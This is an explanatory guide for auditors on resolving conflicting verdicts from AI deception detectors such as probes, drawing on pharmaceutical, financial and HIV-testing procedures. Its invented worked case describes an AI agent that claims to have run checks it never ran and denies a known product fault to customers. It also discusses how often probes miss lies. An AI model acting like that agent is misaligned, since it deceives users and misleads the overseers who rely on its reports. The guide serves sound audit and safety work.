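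Their probe also uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. This method compares each new score with scores from labelled examples and keeps every label for which the new score would not be unusual. A set with one label is a firm verdict, a set with several labels is inconclusive, and an empty set means the statement resembles none of the examples. The auditor chooses how often the set should contain the right label, such as 95% of the time.

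That guarantee is an average, and it holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. It can also be misleading when lies are rare. If 5% of responses are lies, a detector that always answers "honest" is right 95% of the time but catches none of the lies. An auditor can avoid this by calibrating separately on lies and honest responses, so that the guarantee applies to each.

Abstention works best when someone examines the undecided cases. If an auditor runs the detector from the Bayesian example twice, with independent errors, and gives a verdict only when both runs agree, the error rate falls from 6.5% for a single run to 0.7% of the cases that receive a verdict. The auditor abstains on about 12% of responses, and 27% of those are lies. These undecided cases include nearly a third of all the lies, so an auditor who treats "undecided" as "honest" will miss them.

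## What should an auditor do when runs disagree?

When two runs disagree, the auditor should find the cause before deciding what the disagreement means for the model. Adding a third run and taking a majority vote does not identify the cause, and if the detector keeps making the same mistake, the majority verdict will be wrong.

To illustrate the full procedure, suppose an auditor tests a company's AI agent on 200 scenarios, each of which gives it a reason to lie. A probe flags 12 responses in the first run and 5 in the second, but only 3 scenarios are flagged in both. The auditor then rescores the saved responses from the first run, and the probe flags the same 12.

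### Which rules already cover conflicting results?

There seems to be no AI-specific rule for this situation. The closest official guidance is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU. It doesn't cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results. For AI agents, it refers evaluators to other documents, including an example protocol from the nonprofit evaluator METR.

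Other AI guidance covers related problems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces draft guidance that includes analysing and reporting results. It covers only automated benchmarks, which might include a deception test with fixed prompts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal from the AI auditing institute AVERI and others, defines four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should withstand deception. These levels describe how thorough an audit is but don't explain how to interpret two conflicting verdicts.

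Financial auditors do have a rule for conflicting evidence. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, an auditor who gets inconsistent evidence from two sources should do whatever work is necessary to resolve the matter and determine whether it affects the rest of the audit. FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the UK version of the international standard, has nearly the same requirement. The international standard may change, because the board that writes it has been consulting on a revision (IAASB, 2026).

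The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes a more detailed, non-binding procedure for laboratories that find a drug batch outside its permitted range. The laboratory first re-examines the material it has already tested. If that doesn't explain the result, it can retest the original sample and then collect a new one. An AI auditor can follow almost the same order.

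### Write the plan before the first run

Before testing, the auditor should write down the claim under test, the scenarios, the detector, its threshold, the number of runs and the rule for reaching a verdict. The plan should also define what counts as a conflict and limit further testing. Otherwise, someone can keep testing until they get the answer they want. If a model fails a test on 70% of runs, a developer who runs it five times and reports the best result will get a pass 83% of the time ($1-0.7^5$).

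FDA inspectors found that some drug companies repeated a test until the batch passed and then ignored the failures, a practice the FDA calls "testing into compliance". The agency advises laboratories to set the maximum number of retests in advance and not to change it based on the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last allowed retest, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

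The same follow-up should apply after a pass. An auditor who repeats only failed tests can turn failures into passes but never the reverse.

To define a conflict, the auditor needs to know how much the detector normally varies, which they can measure on practice data. In the invented case, the auditor plans two runs with one response per scenario. The runs conflict if their positive agreement (the overlap between their flags) is below 0.8. If they do, the auditor may draw ten new responses for each of up to 50 scenarios, and up to ten more after rewording. The verdict on each scenario can be "deceptive", "no deception found" or "inconclusive".

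### Check that both runs were the same test

The auditor should next compare the records of the two runs, because a difference in the set-up is cheap to find and could explain everything. The most important items are:

- the exact version of the subject model, its system prompt, its temperature and its tools
- the chat template, which is the set of markers that the software puts around each turn of a conversation
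- the layer and tokens that the probe scored
- the probe's weights and threshold

Records can be wrong, especially when a developer hosts the model and can update it without notice. An auditor can check for changes by periodically rescoring a few saved transcripts whose scores are already known, just as chemists test a reference solution to check their instruments for drift. If those scores change between runs, something in the model or the scoring software has changed.

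When runs disagree, an auditor can't discard one just because they dislike its result. The FDA allows a laboratory to invalidate a result only if the laboratory has documented an event that could reasonably have caused the result. By that standard, an auditor could discard a run because it used the wrong chat template, but not merely because its result looks odd.

In the invented case, the records match and the reference transcripts get their usual scores.

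### What the identical 12 flags show

The two runs agree on 189 of the 200 scenarios, or 94.5%, but their positive agreement is only 0.35, which counts as a conflict under the plan.

The flags still aren't random. Something about the three scenarios that both runs flagged makes them more likely to be flagged. If the runs had flagged scenarios independently, they would have had 0.3 scenarios in common on average, and an overlap of three or more would occur about once in 640 tries.

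The fall from 12 flags to 5 is weaker evidence. Nine scenarios lost their flag and two gained one. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 6.5% of the time. The auditor therefore can't conclude that the agent behaved better on the second run.

If the auditor rescored the first run from stored activations, the 12 identical flags confirm only that the probe's arithmetic and threshold are stable. If they ran the saved text through the model again after the second run, the match also makes it unlikely that anyone changed the model since the first run. The auditor should also rescore the second run, since an error there could equally have caused the conflict.

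If the second run's responses also get the same five flags, the auditor can conclude that the verdicts differ because the responses differ. They can't yet tell whether the agent lied in some responses and not others, or whether the probe reacted to harmless differences in wording. The repeated flags also don't make it more likely that the 12 responses are lies, because a frozen probe repeats its mistakes too.

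### Compare the responses, then collect more

Fourteen scenarios were flagged on at least one run. A reviewer who hasn't seen the scores should compare the two responses to each one. Pairs from unflagged scenarios should be mixed in so that the reviewer doesn't expect every pair to contain a lie.

| What the reader finds | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim in one response and a true one in the other | The agent's behaviour varied | Estimate how often it makes the false claim |
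| The same false claim in both, with one flag | The probe missed it once, or flagged it for another reason | Test the probe on more claims of this kind |
| Only true claims, with a flag | The probe raised a false alarm, or the response misleads without a false claim | Look for a misleading omission, then for what triggers the probe |
| A claim that the agent may or may not believe | The evidence can't settle it | Check what the agent believes |

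The auditor then draws new responses to see how often each scenario is flagged. They draw ten for each of the 14 scenarios and ten for each of 36 others, chosen at random from the 186 that neither run flagged. The random group is needed because the first two runs may have missed lies. Similarly, PCAOB rules don't allow financial auditors to project results to a whole population from items they selected for looking suspicious.

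Suppose the probe gives these results:

| Scenarios | New responses | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 3 with a flag on both runs | 30 | 27 (90%) |
| 11 with a flag on one run | 110 | 30 (27%) |
| 36 with no flag on either run | 360 | 5 (1.4%) |

These rates imply about eight flags in a typical run of all 200 scenarios, so counts of 12 and 5 are both unsurprising. The original conflict could have arisen without any change in the agent or the probe. The auditor should calculate the rates from the new responses alone, because the 11 scenarios were grouped together for being flagged in exactly one of the two original runs, and including those runs would pull their rate towards 50%.

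Next, the auditor paraphrases the 14 scenarios, samples again, and compares the new flag rates with those from the original prompts. If a scenario's rate falls from 90% to near zero, some detail of the original wording caused the high rate, and the auditor has to find out whether it affected the agent or the probe. Suppose the rates barely change here.

Changing the detector comes last because a new detector can disagree with the old one for many reasons. By this stage the auditor has a set of saved responses, so a judge can score exactly the same text as the probe, which rules out a difference in the text as the cause of any disagreement. If a judge that sees only the agent's final replies passes most of the responses that the probe flagged, those responses may still be deceptive, because the judge may lack the facts it needs to recognise a lie.

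### Test models whose behaviour is known

The auditor also needs to run the same test on a model known to be honest and on one known to lie, to see how the probe behaves in these scenarios when the right answer is clear.

No model is known to be honest about everything, so the honest control is a model that has no reason to lie in these scenarios and whose answers the auditor has checked. The lying control can be a model organism trained to lie in the same scenarios. Both should be as closely related as possible to the model under audit, because a frozen probe may not work on a distantly related model.

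Suppose the detector almost never flags the honest control on 12 of the 14 scenarios but flags it nearly every time on the other two. Those two ask the agent to speak as a fictional villain, and they are among the three scenarios where the detector flagged the audited agent on both original runs. An auditor who trusted only repeated flags would have kept these two false alarms and dropped many less consistent flags.

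The probe catches 60% of the lies in the lying control, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence of honesty, and an auditor can't clear a scenario just because the probe didn't flag it.

### Find evidence of another kind

The remaining question is whether the flagged statements are false and whether the agent knows it, and more probe runs can't settle that. The PCAOB makes the general point that more evidence of the same type can't compensate for poor quality. According to the FRC, auditors ordinarily get more assurance from consistent evidence of different kinds than from each item on its own.

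Using another test to break a tie can lead to wrong verdicts, as it has in HIV testing. In some programmes, if one test was positive and the next was negative, a third decided the diagnosis. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) advises against this because it produces more false positives. In one study it cites, tiebreakers accounted for 123 of 129 false positives. WHO instead requires three consecutive positive tests for a diagnosis. It also tells countries to check in advance which tests react falsely to the same harmless substances, and to combine tests that share as few of these reactions as possible.

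When HIV test results conflict, US laboratories use another test that measures something different. Pitasi, Patel and colleagues describe the standard procedure since 2014, which begins with a test for HIV antigens and antibodies, followed by a second antibody test. If the results conflict, the laboratory looks for the virus's genetic material. Whatever caused an error in the antibody tests is less likely to affect this one.

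For an AI agent, the equivalent evidence could be a log of its actions, the contents of a database it claims to have updated, or a task it can do only if it knows the truth. The developer's assurances aren't enough. The PCAOB doesn't accept company staff's answers to an auditor's questions as sufficient evidence on their own, and an AI model's account of itself deserves at least as much caution.

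In the invented case, 4 of the 11 scenarios with a single original flag ask the agent to report on checks it has just carried out. The auditor compares the 40 new responses to these scenarios with the logs:

| What the logs show | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The agent claimed a check that it never ran | 18 | 6 |
| The agent's report was accurate | 2 | 14 |

The agent made a false claim in 24 of the 40 responses, or 60%. The probe's verdicts changed between runs because the agent's honesty varied, though the probe also made eight mistakes. The auditor can't tell from the logs alone whether the agent knew its claims were false, so the auditor asks it in a neutral conversation which checks it ran. The agent lists them correctly every time, which is good evidence that it had the information.

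The third scenario that both original runs flagged is simpler. The agent's instructions describe a product fault, but in all ten new responses the agent tells a customer that the product has no known faults. The honest control, given the same instructions, mentions the fault.

In the remaining seven scenarios, the probe flagged 10 of 70 new responses. The statements in these scenarios are about the agent's reasons for its choices, and the auditor has no independent way to check them.

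### Choose a verdict according to the cost of error

The evidence needed for a verdict depends on what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a model lies in the way the audit is testing for. Let $C_M$ be the cost of missing this and $C_A$ the cost of wrongly accusing an honest model. If the auditor has to choose one of the two verdicts, "deceptive" has the lower expected cost when

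$$p>\frac{C_A}{C_A+C_M}.$$

Suppose missing a lie does nine times as much harm as delaying a product over a wrong accusation. The threshold for acting is then a 10% probability of deception. That probability can justify delaying the product, but an auditor who publishes a verdict of "deceptive" at 10% will usually be wrong. The audit report should therefore keep the decision to delay separate from the finding about deception.

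"Inconclusive" is the better verdict when further investigation costs less than the expected cost of either mistake. If investigation costs $c$ and would settle the matter, that range is

$$\frac{c}{C_M}<p<1-\frac{c}{C_A}.$$

With $c=0.2$, the auditor should investigate further whenever the probability of a lie is between about 2% and 80%. In the earlier Bayesian example, one flag and one clear verdict gave a 27% chance of a lie, which is well inside this range. If investigation costs 0.9 units or more, the range disappears and the auditor may as well decide at once.

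WHO cites a model of HIV testing that quantifies a similar trade-off. Among 100,000 people, 1% of whom have HIV, requiring two positive tests gives about 47 false diagnoses, 10 missed infections and 41 inconclusive results. Requiring three gives about 1 false diagnosis, 12 missed infections and 87 inconclusive results, and costs only 0.4% more. People with inconclusive results repeat the full set of tests 14 days later.

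An inconclusive verdict also needs a consequence, or a developer may treat it as a pass. When a laboratory can neither explain nor confirm a drug batch's failed test, the FDA wants the company to give the failure full weight in deciding whether to release the batch. Similarly, under IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)*, a financial auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies their opinion or, if the possible effects are widespread, declines to give one.

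The FDA allows a company to release a batch after an unexplained failure. In its example, the permitted range is 90–110%, the first result is 89.5%, and seven retests are all close to 99%. The laboratory finds no error, but the production records and every other test support the retests, so the company might reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong.

This reasoning doesn't apply directly to an AI model. The eight drug results come from one uniform sample, so they should agree, but a model's responses can genuinely differ, and one lie among eight responses may be what the auditor is looking for. The FDA makes a similar exception for tests of whether a batch is uniform, where an extreme value may be accurate.

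In the invented case, the auditor can conclude that the model was deceptive in five scenarios. Two more were false alarms, and seven are inconclusive. For the other 186, the auditor can report only that the test found no deception, which is weak evidence of honesty because the probe missed 40% of the lying control's lies. An obvious next step is to read the responses behind the five flags in the random group.

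If an auditor confirms that an agent lied about its own work, any other test that relied on the agent's reports also needs checking. The FDA requires companies to extend the investigation of a confirmed failure to related batches, and an auditor could similarly test other models that share the agent's training.

### How access limits the procedure

An auditor can carry out all of these steps only if they can run the model and read its activations.

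| What the auditor has | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Saved transcripts | Read the responses and rescore them with a judge | Sample new responses or rescore a probe |
| Ordinary use of the model | Also resample and reword | Rescore a probe or be sure that the model hasn't changed |
| The model's word probabilities | Also use detectors based on "yes" and "no" probabilities | Rescore a probe |
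| Saved activations for each response | Rescore a probe and change its threshold | Apply the probe to new responses without the developer's help |
| The model and its internals | Every step, if they also have the logs | |

If the developer runs the probe and hands over only the verdicts, the auditor can't tell whether a conflict came from the probe or the responses. With the scores, the auditor can at least see which responses were near the threshold. The PCAOB considers evidence more reliable when an auditor obtains it directly, and it expects auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that a company produces.

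A developer that won't share its model could still save the activations. For a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, one layer takes about 16 kilobytes per token, so 200 responses of 300 tokens need about 1 gigabyte. If the detector is a linear probe that averages its token scores, the developer can save just the average activation for each response, about 3 megabytes in total, because scoring that average gives the same result. But the auditor then can't check a different way of combining token scores.

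*Frontier AI Auditing* includes deep, secure access to non-public information in its definition of an audit. If that access covers the audited model's activations and logs, an auditor could carry out the whole procedure.

Before testing begins, an auditor who agrees to a narrower scope should secure the right to investigate conflicting results. If the scope covers only two runs of a probe and they disagree, an inconclusive verdict may be the only one the auditor can honestly report.

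The FRC also counts some refusals as audit evidence, such as when managers refuse to provide a statement the auditor requested. A developer may have good security reasons for withholding activations, so a refusal isn't proof of a problem, but the auditor should report it.

### What the report must state

A reader should be able to see how the auditor reached the verdict and judge whether the conflict undermines it. The report therefore needs to include:

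- the exact claim under test, including whose beliefs count and whether role-play counts as lying
- the subject model's version and settings
- the detector's training data, layer, pooling rule and threshold, and its error rates on the two control models
- the plan, the date it was fixed, and every departure from it
- every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with a documented reason for any that the auditor set aside
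- for each pair of runs, the number of items that both flagged, that only one flagged, and that neither flagged
- what happened after rescoring, resampling, rewording and changing the detector
- all other evidence, including anything that contradicts the verdict
- what access the auditor lacked, and any redactions or delays that the developer imposed
- the verdict on each claim, and what evidence could change it

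An average can't replace the individual results. In an FDA example with the same permitted range of 90–110%, results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, and so do results of 80, 85 and 105. Both averages pass, but the first set suggests that the batch really is at the limit, while the second suggests that the test may be unreliable. Similarly, an average of 8.5 flags over two runs would hide the difference between 12 and 5, and that only three scenarios appeared in both.

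For the invented case, the main finding could read: "In one of 200 scenarios, the agent denied a known product fault in all ten follow-up responses. In four others, it claimed in 24 of 40 responses to have run checks that it had not run. We could not determine whether its statements in seven other scenarios were deceptive. The detector misses many lies, so the agent may also have been deceptive in the remaining scenarios."
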